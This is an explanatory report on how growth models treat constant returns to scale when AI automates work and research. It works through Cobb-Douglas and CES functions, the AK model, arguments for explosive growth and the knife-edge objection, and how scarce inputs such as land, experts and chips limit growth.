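# Constant returns to scale in AI growth models, and what happens when research inputs are scarce

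## What constant returns to scale means

Economists study long-run growth with models, small systems of equations that link an economy's output to the machines, workers and knowledge used to produce it. Some now apply these models to artificial intelligence, to work out how fast output or technology would grow if machines took over more of the work, including research. The answers vary enormously. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research but automation reaches only 5% in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its quantities become infinite. In other models with slightly different equations, growth hardly speeds up.

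Much of the difference comes from what a model assumes about scale, meaning how output changes when inputs multiply. Under constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output. This assumption is plausible, but it describes what happens only when every input doubles. People can build more machines but not more land, so the inputs they can actually double may be quite different from the full list.

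### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity changes over a period, usually a year. Under linear growth, the quantity gains the same amount each period (100, 110, 120, 130), so its growth rate falls from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage each period (100, 110, 121, 133), so its doubling time stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

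The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after 50 years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = g·x, where g is a constant growth rate. The hyperbolic column follows dx/dt = h·x², so its growth rate is h·x, which rises with x. The columns are hard to tell apart for the first half-century, which is one reason people disagree about which pattern a given series follows.

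Computing power, or compute, is a current example of exponential growth. It comes from specialised chips, whose speed engineers measure in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of statistics, reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which means it doubles every nine months. If the chips sold in one quarter provide 1 unit of compute, the quarterly totals at nine-month intervals over three years are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

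Human population is the classic case of hyperbolic growth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted a curve to the figures from 1700 to 2000 and found that it reaches infinity in 2030. If a quantity grows hyperbolically, a graph of one divided by that quantity over time is a straight line sloping down to zero. The graph for population stayed close to such a line for most of those three centuries but departed from it after 2000, and Yakovenko now expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030. A hyperbolic equation can therefore describe an acceleration well for a long time and still be wrong about where it ends, because factors outside the equation eventually dominate.

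### Production functions and homogeneity

A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is labour. The best-known specific form is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a·L^(1−a). Its exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, so with a = 0.4, an extra 1% of capital raises output by about 0.4%, and an extra 1% of labour raises it by about 0.6%.

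The mathematical name for the scale assumption is homogeneity. A function is homogeneous of degree n, as Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, defines it, if multiplying all its inputs by any positive number c multiplies its value by c^n. Constant returns to scale is the case of degree one:

F(cK, cL) = c·F(K, L)

A degree above one means increasing returns to scale, and a degree between zero and one means decreasing returns. Many functions have no degree. For example, doubling both inputs of x + y² doubles its value when y is zero and quadruples it when x is zero, so no single exponent fits.

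Suppose Y = K^0.4·L^0.6, where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. With 100 units of each input, output is 100 units. Doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, to 200^0.4·200^0.6 = 200. Doubling capital alone raises output only to about 132, since 2^0.4 is about 1.32, and doubling labour alone raises it to about 152. The two effects multiply to a doubling (1.32 × 1.52 ≈ 2) because the exponents add up to one.

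If capital increases in blocks of 100 while labour stays at 100, the first block adds 32 units of output, the second 23 and the third 19. This is diminishing marginal product, where the marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. It concerns one input growing while the rest stay fixed, so it is different from decreasing returns to scale, though readers new to economics often confuse the two. HET Website's *Returns to Scale*, part of a reference site on the history of economic thought, gives a Cobb-Douglas example with exponents 0.6 and 0.7, in which each input has a diminishing marginal product but doubling both multiplies output by about 2.5.

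### The replication argument

The usual reason for expecting constant returns is a thought experiment. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, Jones (2019) uses the example of a computer factory. To double production, a company builds an equivalent factory across the street, with equivalent workers and materials. The second factory makes as many computers as the first, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. The argument doesn't involve knowledge of how computers are made.

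The argument depends on counting every input. Most supposed cases of decreasing returns leave one out. Doubling the number of fishing boats in the North Sea will not double the catch, but the sea is also an input and, as HET Website points out, it has not doubled. Similarly, a firm that grows too large for its managers to run has doubled its workers and machines but not its management.

The copies also must not interfere with each other. If the second factory pollutes the river that cools the first, the two factories produce less than twice the output of one. (One could equally say that the river was an input that nobody counted.) And it must be possible to duplicate every input.

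Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, held that the production function F does not depend on whether anyone can copy all the inputs. F describes what two North Seas would yield even if there is only one. In a short companion paper, *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), he dismissed the objection from fixed factors as a red herring, because a single activity can double its land by taking land from another. This reply works for his purpose, which was to show how markets can and cannot price inputs. It helps much less with the growth of a whole economy, which has no other activity to take land from. The economy's production function may have constant returns and output may still fail to double, because nobody can double all the inputs.

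Romer also acknowledged that the principle is partly an article of faith and partly a definition. If a supposedly exact copy behaves differently, we naturally conclude that some relevant condition differed and should have been listed as an input. This makes it hard to imagine evidence against replication itself, so disputes about constant returns tend to become disputes about which inputs to count.

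Copying also sets only a lower limit on output, because doubled inputs may have a better use than building the same thing again. For example, twice the steel makes a pipeline of the same length with twice the circumference, and HET Website notes that this more than doubles its volume (it quadruples). Constant returns to scale holds when no such gains remain, which is more plausible for an economy that already has many factories than for a firm with one.

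### Rival inputs and ideas

A second computer factory needs its own machines and staff, but it can use the same computer design as the first. Economists call machines and staff rival inputs, because using them in one place prevents their use in another. A design is non-rival, because any number of factories can use it at once. Skills are also rival, since a person who can add cannot be in two offices at the same time. As Romer observed, training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a finished design costs almost nothing.

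The replication argument therefore covers rival inputs only. Write X for all the rival inputs together and A for the stock of ideas. Copying the factory shows that F(A, cX) = c·F(A, X), with A unchanged. If better ideas raise output at all, then multiplying ideas and rival inputs together by a c greater than one must do more:

F(cA, cX) > c·F(A, X)

Production has constant returns to rival inputs and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together. Romer illustrated this with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a disk drive design, then builds the drive with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the total storage it produces, using the same design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a drive that holds 50% more, doubling the factories and workers as well would triple the total storage.

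A trained AI model is non-rival in much the same way, since a company can train it once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* derives increasing returns from this. If prices don't fall, doubling the compute used to run a model doubles both the number of copies and the output. Doubling the compute used for training produces a better model, which gets more output from each unit of running compute. Epoch's earlier estimates, which it calls substantially uncertain, suggest that a tenfold increase in training compute can substitute for roughly a tenfold increase in running compute. If so, output is proportional to the product of the two, and doubling both quadruples it.

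Epoch AI also describes a toy economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on. Each time the chip stock doubles, accumulated training compute doubles too, which raises the growth rate and makes growth hyperbolic. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that all output goes into making more of them, so it illustrates a mechanism but is of little use for predicting actual dates. The returns would also eventually run out, because in practice training and running compute can be traded off over only a few orders of magnitude, and each task presumably has a point past which more training doesn't help.

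### Euler's theorem

Constant returns has a consequence for incomes as well, by way of a result that the mathematician Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. For a function of degree one, multiply each input by its marginal product, add up the results, and the total is output:

K·(∂F/∂K) + L·(∂F/∂L) = F(K, L)

The proof is to differentiate both sides of F(cK, cL) = c·F(K, L) with respect to c, then set c equal to one. In the running example, with 100 units of each input and 100 of output, the marginal product of capital is 0.4 and that of labour is 0.6. If each unit earns its marginal product, capital receives 40 and labour receives 60, which uses up all the output. The exponent a is therefore also capital's share of output, and economists can estimate it from income statistics, provided that markets pay inputs their marginal products. Philip Wicksteed stated in 1894 that these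 payments exhaust the product, and HET Website credits A. W. Flux with noticing in the same year that this result was Euler's theorem.

When ideas are counted as an input, there is not enough output to pay every input its marginal product. If Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6, where A is the stock of ideas, paying capital and labour their marginal products uses up all of output. The marginal product of A is Y/A, so paying for ideas in the same way would take A × Y/A, which is all of output again. If output is 100, the payments would total 200. As Jones explains, at least one input must then earn less than its marginal product. Growth theorists have dealt with this by assuming either that discoveries benefit people who never paid for them or that firms with some monopoly power charge more than their costs and fund research from the profit.

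### All inputs, or only the reproducible ones

A reproducible input, such as machinery, is one whose stock people can increase by investing output in it. A scarce input has a stock that is fixed or grows more slowly than the others over the period in question. A production function can have constant returns to all its inputs together but sharply decreasing returns to the reproducible ones alone. Growth depends on the returns to the reproducible inputs, because they are the only ones an economy can accumulate by investing.

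In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the 1956 paper behind most later growth models, Solow wrote that constant returns to capital and labour amounts to assuming "no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land". If land were scarce, capital and labour together would have decreasing returns. His model still has a milder version of this problem, because capital comes from saved output while the labour force grows at its own rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of advanced AI, starts from the same kind of function and the same asymmetry between capital and labour.

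In the running example, labour stays at 100 while capital doubles three times, from 100 to 800. Output rises by 32% with each doubling, from 100 to 132, 174 and then 230. If machines could do all the work and nothing else were needed, the three doublings would raise output to 800, and investment alone could keep growth going. The next section derives the condition for this.

A scarce input limits output far less when its share is small, at least in a Cobb-Douglas function. The effect also depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.05, matching the 5% share that Trammell and Korinek use as an illustration, and capital and labour together have 0.95. Doubling capital and labour on the same land multiplies output by 1.93. After ten doublings, output is about 724 times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times under constant returns to capital and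 labour.

Which inputs count as scarce depends on the length of time a model covers. Compute is reproducible over a decade, because firms can spend money to get more chips, but it is close to fixed over six months. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the memory for them, and supply grows only as fast as the slowest part of that supply chain. Two economists could agree on the same constant-returns production function and still disagree about whether AI progress will speed up, because one is considering a decade and the other six months.

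## When growth needs only inputs that can be made

If an economy could make every input that production needs, investment alone could keep output growing, without new ideas or extra workers. Growth might fade, hold steady or accelerate, depending on the returns to these reproducible inputs together.

Call the total stock of these inputs K, and suppose that output is B·K^θ. B is a fixed level of productivity, and θ (theta) is the elasticity of output with respect to K. People invest a share s of output, while a share δ (delta) of the stock wears out each year. The stock then changes at the rate

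dK/dt = s·B·K^θ − δ·K

Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth rate = s·B·K^(θ−1) − δ

If θ is below one, the exponent θ − 1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as K rises. Growth stops once all investment goes into replacing what wears out, which happens at K = (s·B/δ)^(1/(1−θ)). If θ is exactly one, the growth rate doesn't depend on K, so the stock grows at s·B − δ indefinitely. If θ is above one, the growth rate rises with K and growth is hyperbolic, unless K starts so small that wear exceeds investment.

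The table shows the yearly growth rate of K for s = 0.25, B = 1/3 and δ = 0.05, starting from K = 1. In all four economies, K initially grows at 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year.

| θ | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | K stops at 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% | K stops at 165 |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | steady growth |
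| 1.1 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 9.7% | 27.6% | infinite in year 183 |

Growth that eventually fades can still be large in total. With θ = 0.9, the stock increases about tenfold in the first century and is still growing at 1.6% a year at the end.

Crossing the threshold of one doesn't guarantee fast acceleration either. With θ = 1.1 again but no depreciation, the stock after t years is K = (1 − t/120)^(−10), which becomes infinite after 120 years. Its growth rate starts at 8.3% and takes 60 years to double and 87 years to reach 30%.

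Economists call the case θ = 1 the AK model, because they usually write it as Y = A·K. (This report uses B instead of A, because A stands for ideas here.) Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, traced it to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, whose models from the 1930s and 1940s made output proportional to capital. In such an economy, investing more raises growth permanently. Doubling s from 25% to 50% in the example lifts growth from 3.3% to 11.7% a year. With θ = 0.4, the same doubling raises the final stock from 2.3 to 7.4, but growth still ends. Solow doubted the AK model partly because, if faster growth took only a higher rate of investment, it would be hard to explain why more poor countries had not achieved it.

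He also pointed out that growth fades in his model because of diminishing returns to capital, not because of constant returns to scale, as is commonly thought. If Y = K^0.4·L^0.8, doubling both capital and labour multiplies output by 2.3, but growth from investment still fades when the labour force is fixed.

### A core of reproducible goods

Taken literally, the AK model describes an economy with no land or labour, and economists long dismissed it for that reason. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, showed that steady growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that the economy can produce with constant returns and without using any non-reproducible input, directly or indirectly.

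His basic model has two sectors. One uses capital to make more capital, with constant returns. The other combines capital with a fixed amount of land to make consumption goods. If capital has an exponent of 0.4 in the consumption sector and the capital stock grows at 5% a year, consumption grows at 2% a year, even though every consumption good requires land. Extra land would raise the level of consumption but not its growth rate.

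The core can contain several goods. Rebelo also considered an economy with machines and human skills, each of which takes both machines and skills to produce. Increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns, but doubling both doubles the output of both, which makes sustained growth possible. Capital goods outside the core can depend on land, as long as the core does not depend on those goods. A tax on producing core goods permanently slows growth, while a tax on capital goods outside the core generally has no effect on the growth rate.

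Trammell and Korinek describe an AI version of this economy in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumption goods still requires people. With Cobb-Douglas production of consumption goods and a capital exponent of 0.4, a machine stock growing at 30% a year would raise consumption by 12% a year, and labour would keep a constant share of income. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form. If people were harder to replace in making consumption goods, the machine stock could grow very fast while consumption grew only as fast as workers' productivity.

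Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, relaxed the requirement in a different way. They kept labour and other fixed inputs in production and let capital have diminishing returns at every point. The marginal product of capital falls as the stock grows, but it never falls below some positive number B. The simplest such function is

f(K) = B·K + g(K)

where g is a part with ordinary diminishing returns, such as the output of machines working alongside people. For example, let f(K) = K/3 + K^0.4/5 and keep s and δ as before. The growth rate is 8.3% when K is 1, 4.6% when K is 10 and 3.6% when K is 100, and it approaches 3.3%. So returns need to be constant only in the limit.

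In Jones and Manuelli's model, people choose how much to save, whereas this example fixes the saving rate. They keep investing as long as the return exceeds the rate at which they discount the future. In the standard model, the marginal product of capital falls until further investment isn't worthwhile. A floor under the marginal product prevents this if B − δ exceeds the discount rate. If the floor is too low or savers are too impatient, growth still stops.

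### When machines replace workers

AI that can do human work would create this kind of floor. Suppose that K1 is equipment for workers to use, such as tools and buildings, and K2 is the stock of AI systems and robots that do the work themselves. If each unit of K2 does as much work as b people, output is

Y = K1^a·(L + b·K2)^(1−a)

This function has constant returns to K1, K2 and L together, as the replication argument requires. Now hold the number of people fixed and let total capital K grow, with a share z of it as equipment and the rest as machine workers. Output per unit of capital is

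Y/K = z^a·(L/K + b·(1−z))^(1−a)

As K grows, L/K shrinks towards zero and Y/K approaches the constant z^a·(b·(1−z))^(1−a). With a = 0.4, z = 0.4, b = 0.5 and 100 people, output per unit of capital is 0.81 when K is 100, 0.40 when K is 1,000 and 0.343 when K is 10,000, and its limit is 0.337. With the same s and δ as before, growth settles at 3.4% a year, whereas without machine workers it would eventually fall to zero.

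Trammell and Korinek work out what happens when firms choose the most productive split instead of a fixed one. In this example, firms would build no machine workers until capital per person reached 1.33. Beyond that point, output is Y = 0.337·K + 0.673·L, which is linear in capital and labor. Each person still adds 0.673 units of output, but further investment no longer raises that amount, and people's share of output tends to zero as capital per person grows.

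The economy's growth rate depends heavily on b. If each unit of K2 did the work of five people instead of half a person, the limit of Y/K would be 1.34 and steady growth would be 28.5% a year. An economy with exactly constant returns can therefore grow far faster than an economy growing hyperbolically does for most of its history.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to make this calculation realistic. They use "explosive growth" to mean world output rising by more than 30% in a year, whether or not the growth rate is increasing. Their model has a labour exponent of 0.7, a capital exponent of 0.3 and no technological progress. Investment can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. They estimated that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at the prices of the time. At that cost, saving 20% of output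 is enough for steady growth of 30% a year.

The estimate is fragile. Its figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, comes from a report that also gives 10^16 as plausible. At 10^16, the cost per worker would be $150,000, and the same formula gives growth of about 6%. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from heavy demand. On the other hand, hardware gets cheaper over time, and AI systems might come to do more with a given amount of computing than brains do. The calculation shows that 30% growth needs no increasing returns if AI workers are cheap enough, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they will be.

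### The argument from history

The case for accelerating growth adds ideas to this picture, and its supporters present it largely as an account of the past. Davidson (2021) set it out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long review for the funder Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument.

It starts with the premise that, for most of history, every major input except land was reproducible (Davidson calls such inputs "accumulable"). When a society produced more food, more children survived, so higher output led to more workers as well as more tools. A larger population also had more ideas.

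The next premise is that these inputs together had increasing returns. Once someone found a better method, every farm could use it, so doubling people, tools and ideas more than doubled output, even though land was limited.

If both premises hold, growth should have sped up, and the record suggests that it did. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The hyperbolic rise in population that Yakovenko measured is consistent with this. Davidson also cites a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that had long been isolated from each other. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as we would expect if more people produce more ideas.

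This loop ended around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output could still produce more capital and ideas, but it no longer produced more workers, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

The last premise is that sufficiently capable AI would restore the loop. Output could buy AI workers that would produce both goods and ideas, so labour would again be an input that people can make.

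Erdil and Besiroglu express the argument as a condition on two numbers, θ and r. Write output as Y = A·K^θ, where A is the stock of ideas and K is all the reproducible inputs, including AI workers if they exist. Let r be the returns to research effort, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and let research spending rise in step with output. Along a steady path, each doubling of output also doubles K and research input. The larger K then contributes a fraction θ of the next doubling of output, and better technology contributes a fraction r. Growth is steady if r + θ = 1, fades if the sum is lower, and is hyperbolic if it is higher.

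For r they use 0.32, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the US economy. With a capital exponent of 0.4 and no way to make workers, the sum is 0.72, so growth cannot sustain itself without a rising population. If labour becomes reproducible, its exponent of 0.6 joins capital's, θ becomes one and the sum is 1.32. (The figure of 0.32 describes a modern economy, so it can only illustrate what happened before 1880.)

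The historical premises are the least secure part of the argument. Estimates of ancient output are very uncertain, and Davidson acknowledges that most papers on the very long run describe a single transition around the industrial revolution instead of a smooth acceleration. His colleague David Roodman's model, which uses the increasing-returns mechanism, underpredicts how fast growth rose at that time. If the mechanism didn't operate continuously in the past, we have less reason to expect it to restart.

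The later premises don't depend on ancient data. Davidson estimated a more than one-in-three chance that AI able to replace all human workers would lead to growth above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds of such growth this century if that kind of AI arrives.

### The knife-edge objection

Growth theorists have an old complaint about models like these, which is that their behaviour changes completely with a tiny change in an exponent. Robert Lucas had pointed out that even slightly diminishing returns to capital rule out permanent growth. Solow added that slightly increasing returns are just as destructive to a model of steady growth. He took θ = 1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from constant returns that might be impossible to detect in real data. The time until output becomes infinite is

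(K/Y) / (s·(θ − 1))

If θ is 1.05, the capital stock is worth one year's output and the saving rate is 10%, output becomes infinite in 200 years. For this to take a million years, θ would have to be 1.00001. Steady growth requires θ to be exactly one, and Solow remarked that anyone expecting such luck "would have to believe in the tooth fairy".

Samuel Hammond raised the same objection to the AI literature in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In his view, the forecasts of explosive growth by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu follow trivially from knife-edge assumptions, because once AI removes labour from the production function, output depends only on things that output can buy.

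The knife-edge objection is strong against models of steady growth, but it is hard to apply to models of accelerating growth. Growth is exponential only when r + θ = 1, and hyperbolic whenever the sum is greater. If r is 0.32, any θ above 0.68 produces hyperbolic growth, so Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion can hold even if they are considerably wrong about the returns to reproducible inputs. Davidson uses the knife-edge problem against the forecast that growth will remain exponential. He found it surprisingly hard to explain why it should, and concluded that the steady growth since 1900 may be temporary.

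Solow wrote that if the data strongly supported constant returns to capital, economists would have to reconsider and perhaps look for a reason why they had to hold, though he thought the data, if anything, pointed the other way. Full automation might supply such a reason. In the models he was criticising, labour was a separate input, so an exponent of one on capital alone would have been a coincidence. If machines can do all the work, doubling capital means doubling both the factories and their staff, so θ = 1 follows from the replication argument. This holds only to the extent that production needs nothing scarce, such as land.

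Hammond's more serious challenge is to the value of r. He doubts that research returns measured in today's economy would hold up if the number of researchers increased vastly, and expects them to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody has measured r under those conditions. If it were zero, the safety margin would disappear and the knife-edge would return, so growth would eventually fade if θ were even slightly below one.

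He also argues that increasing returns in one sector need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may grow more efficient with size, but eventually people will have all the pizza they want and buy hamburgers instead, and better pizza ovens do little to improve hamburgers. In a related model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms keep entering and spread research effort more thinly, at exactly the rate that keeps growth exponential. This would explain steady growth without relying on an exponent that happens to have the right value. Davidson takes the possibility seriously but finds some of the model's implications implausible. It requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and it implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms.

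Growth can accelerate slowly even when returns to scale are well above one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with θ = 1, r = 0.32 and research progress proportional to the number of researchers, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.24. A tenfold increase in the growth rate would take a roughly 13,000-fold increase in output. If growth of 30% a year came soon after full automation, most of the jump would have to come from cheap AI workers, as in the calculation with constant returns, rather than from the feedback through ideas.

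### Training once and running many copies

AI may have a source of increasing returns that human labour lacks. Twice as many people can do twice as much work and make discoveries faster, but each new worker must be educated separately. Training a better AI model improves every copy at once. In *Train Once, Deploy Many*, Epoch AI derives the size of this effect from two assumptions.

Let I be the compute that runs a model and T the compute that trained it. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so output is proportional to I. The other is that training can replace running compute at a fixed rate. If training compute rises tenfold, the same output takes 10^c times less running compute, for some positive number c. Developers already make such trades. They can train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, which makes it cheaper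 to run, or they can save on training and have the model generate many answers and select the best. Together the two assumptions imply that output is proportional to

I·T^c

This function is homogeneous of degree 1 + c. Epoch AI's rough estimate of c = 1 gives the quadrupling described earlier. If c is only 0.1, doubling both kinds of compute still multiplies output by 2.14. The argument therefore holds for any positive c.

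Epoch AI's toy economy, in which chips produce more chips, shows what this does to growth. Let K be the stock of chips, with a share q of them training models and the rest running them:

dK/dt ∝ (1−q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K

Each doubling of T multiplies the growth rate of K by 2^c. If T rises roughly in proportion to K, the system behaves like the capital equation with θ = 1 + c.

One objection is that no amount of training can make up for having almost no compute to run the model, or the reverse. Epoch AI replies that one needs to substitute for the other only while the ratio of T to I stays within fixed limits. An economy can expand both in proportion, so returns still increase.

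The tasks themselves set a stricter limit, because producing one token (a word or part of a word) must take at least about one arithmetic operation, however good the model. If returns increased forever, enough chips would eventually produce tokens with less computation than that. Epoch AI therefore claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings of the compute stock. It also assumes stable prices. If AI systems produced so much of something that its price collapsed, doubling the compute could more than double the quantity while adding far less to its value.

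## What one scarce input does to growth

In models with constant returns to scale, a shortage of land or trained experts can stop growth almost at once or hardly affect it, depending on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one and how long it stays scarce.

### The constant-elasticity function

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces the concept to John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, firms that minimise costs reduce their use of it relative to the other by about σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

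In 1961, Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced a production function in which σ is the same for any mix of inputs. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. For a plentiful input K and a scarce input T, it is

Y = [(1−w)·K^ρ + w·T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and w is the weight on the scarce input. Multiplying K and T by c multiplies the bracket by c^ρ and output by c, so the function has constant returns for every σ. At σ = 1 the formula breaks down because ρ is zero, but as σ approaches one the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form K^(1−w)·T^w.

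The table weights both inputs equally and holds T at 1. The percentages are the scarce input's share of income if each input earns its marginal product.

| K | Output, σ = 0.5 | T's share | Output, σ = 1 | T's share | Output, σ = 2 | T's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.16 | 50% | 4.33 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 10 | 50% | 30.25 | 9% |
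| Limit | 2 | 100% | infinite | 50% | infinite | 0% |

With σ = 0.5, the function simplifies to 2K/(K+1), so output stays below 2 however large K gets. The changes in shares follow a rule that *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) calls the standard proposition. Under constant returns, the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one.

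The scarce input can earn more even as its share of income falls. When K is 100, it earns 1.96 (a 99% share) if σ is 0.5, and 2.75 (a 9% share) if σ is 2. The plentiful input is at much greater risk of losing income. If σ is 0.5, its total earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.02 as its quantity rises a hundredfold, which leaves investors little reason to build so much of it.

If people invest 25% of output and 5% of K wears out each year, output stops growing at 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and at 5 when σ is 1. When σ is 2, growth never stops. Output per unit of K falls towards 0.25 but never below it, the kind of floor Jones and Manuelli required, and growth settles at 1.25% a year.

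If σ is below one and both inputs start at 1, the ceiling on output is w^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. With equal weights, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 2 to 512. The ceiling is also higher when the scarce input has a smaller share, but not always by much. An input that initially receives 5% of income caps output at 20 times its starting level if σ is 0.5, but at only 2.1 times if σ is 0.2.

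This makes forecasts very sensitive to a number that economists usually estimate from modest changes in the mix of inputs. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post on the growth effects of AI, argues that the current σ for the whole economy isn't enough to show whether a bottleneck exists. A high average could hide one essential task that nothing can replace. Estimates of σ for AI laboratories, covered in a later section, also have to be extrapolated far beyond their data.

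### The fixed-factor multiplier

The Cobb-Douglas case is worth working through because a fixed input there stops growth from investment alone but not growth from investment and better technology together. Suppose that

Y = A·K^0.9·T^0.1

where A is technology, K is everything reproducible, including machine workers, and T is a fixed amount of land. If A is constant, this is the earlier economy with θ = 0.9, in which the capital stock stopped at 165.

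Now let A grow by 1% a year. Because T doesn't grow, the growth rate of output is

g_Y = g_A + 0.9·g_K

On a steady path, capital grows as fast as output, so g_Y = g_A/0.1, or 10% a year. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which lets capital grow by 1%. That capital raises output by another 0.9%, which lets capital grow further. The gains of 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on add up to 10%.

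In general, the multiplier is one divided by the fixed input's share of income. Trammell and Korinek compare an economy in which capital has a third of income and labour is the fixed input, with a multiplier of 1.5, to an automated one in which only land is fixed. If land's share is 5%, the multiplier is 20, so the same technical progress would support growth more than ten times as fast. They expect natural resources to be a weak constraint for the foreseeable future, since these earn less than 5% of income and that share isn't noticeably rising. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. (A later section discusses a calibrated model with a 10% fixed factor.)

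The multiplier describes long-run growth, which the economy can take a long time to reach. With the saving and depreciation rates used earlier and capital initially growing at 3.3% a year, output growth starts at 4% and rises to 6.3% after 50 years and 8% after a century.

The multiplier is also constant only if σ is exactly one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and land again starts with 10% of income. After capital grows tenfold, land receives 53% of income and the multiplier has fallen from 10 to 1.9. After a hundredfold increase, land receives 92% and the multiplier is 1.1. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that if land is the binding constraint and σ is below one, long-run growth can only be as fast as the technical progress that makes land more productive. If σ is above one, land's share shrinks towards zero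 and the multiplier rises without limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for hyperbolic growth is r + θ > 1, where θ is the reproducible inputs' share of income. By the same calculation, θ falls as those inputs accumulate if σ is 0.5. With r = 0.32, r + θ would drop below one after capital had grown only about fourfold.

### How long an input stays scarce

An economy can get more of most of the inputs people worry about, unlike land, which is fixed. Doing so can take anywhere from minutes to generations, depending on the input.

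| Speed | Examples | What expansion requires | Within a year | Within a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Land | Not possible | Scarce | Scarce |
| Slow | Population, trained experts | Births, years of training | Scarce | Mostly scarce |
| Delayed | Chips, power stations | New factories and construction | Largely scarce | Reproducible |
| Quick | Copies of software | Chips to run them on | Reproducible | Reproducible |

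Chips show how much the time period matters. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the total computing capacity of installed Nvidia AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, capacity grows by 7% in a month and about 4,000-fold in a decade.

Suppose that, in the CES economy with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, K jumps from 1 to 100 within a month and T doubles every ten months. Output at first rises only from 1 to 1.98, because T has hardly changed. After ten months T is 2 and output is 3.9, and after twenty months T is 4 and output is 7.7. As long as K stays well ahead, output keeps growing at about the same rate as T.

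An input can also change groups. Software copies can be added quickly only while there are spare chips to run them, and after that their number grows no faster than the supply of chips. Conversely, if an AI system learned an expert's job, adding more of that expertise would require buying more computing power instead of spending years training people.

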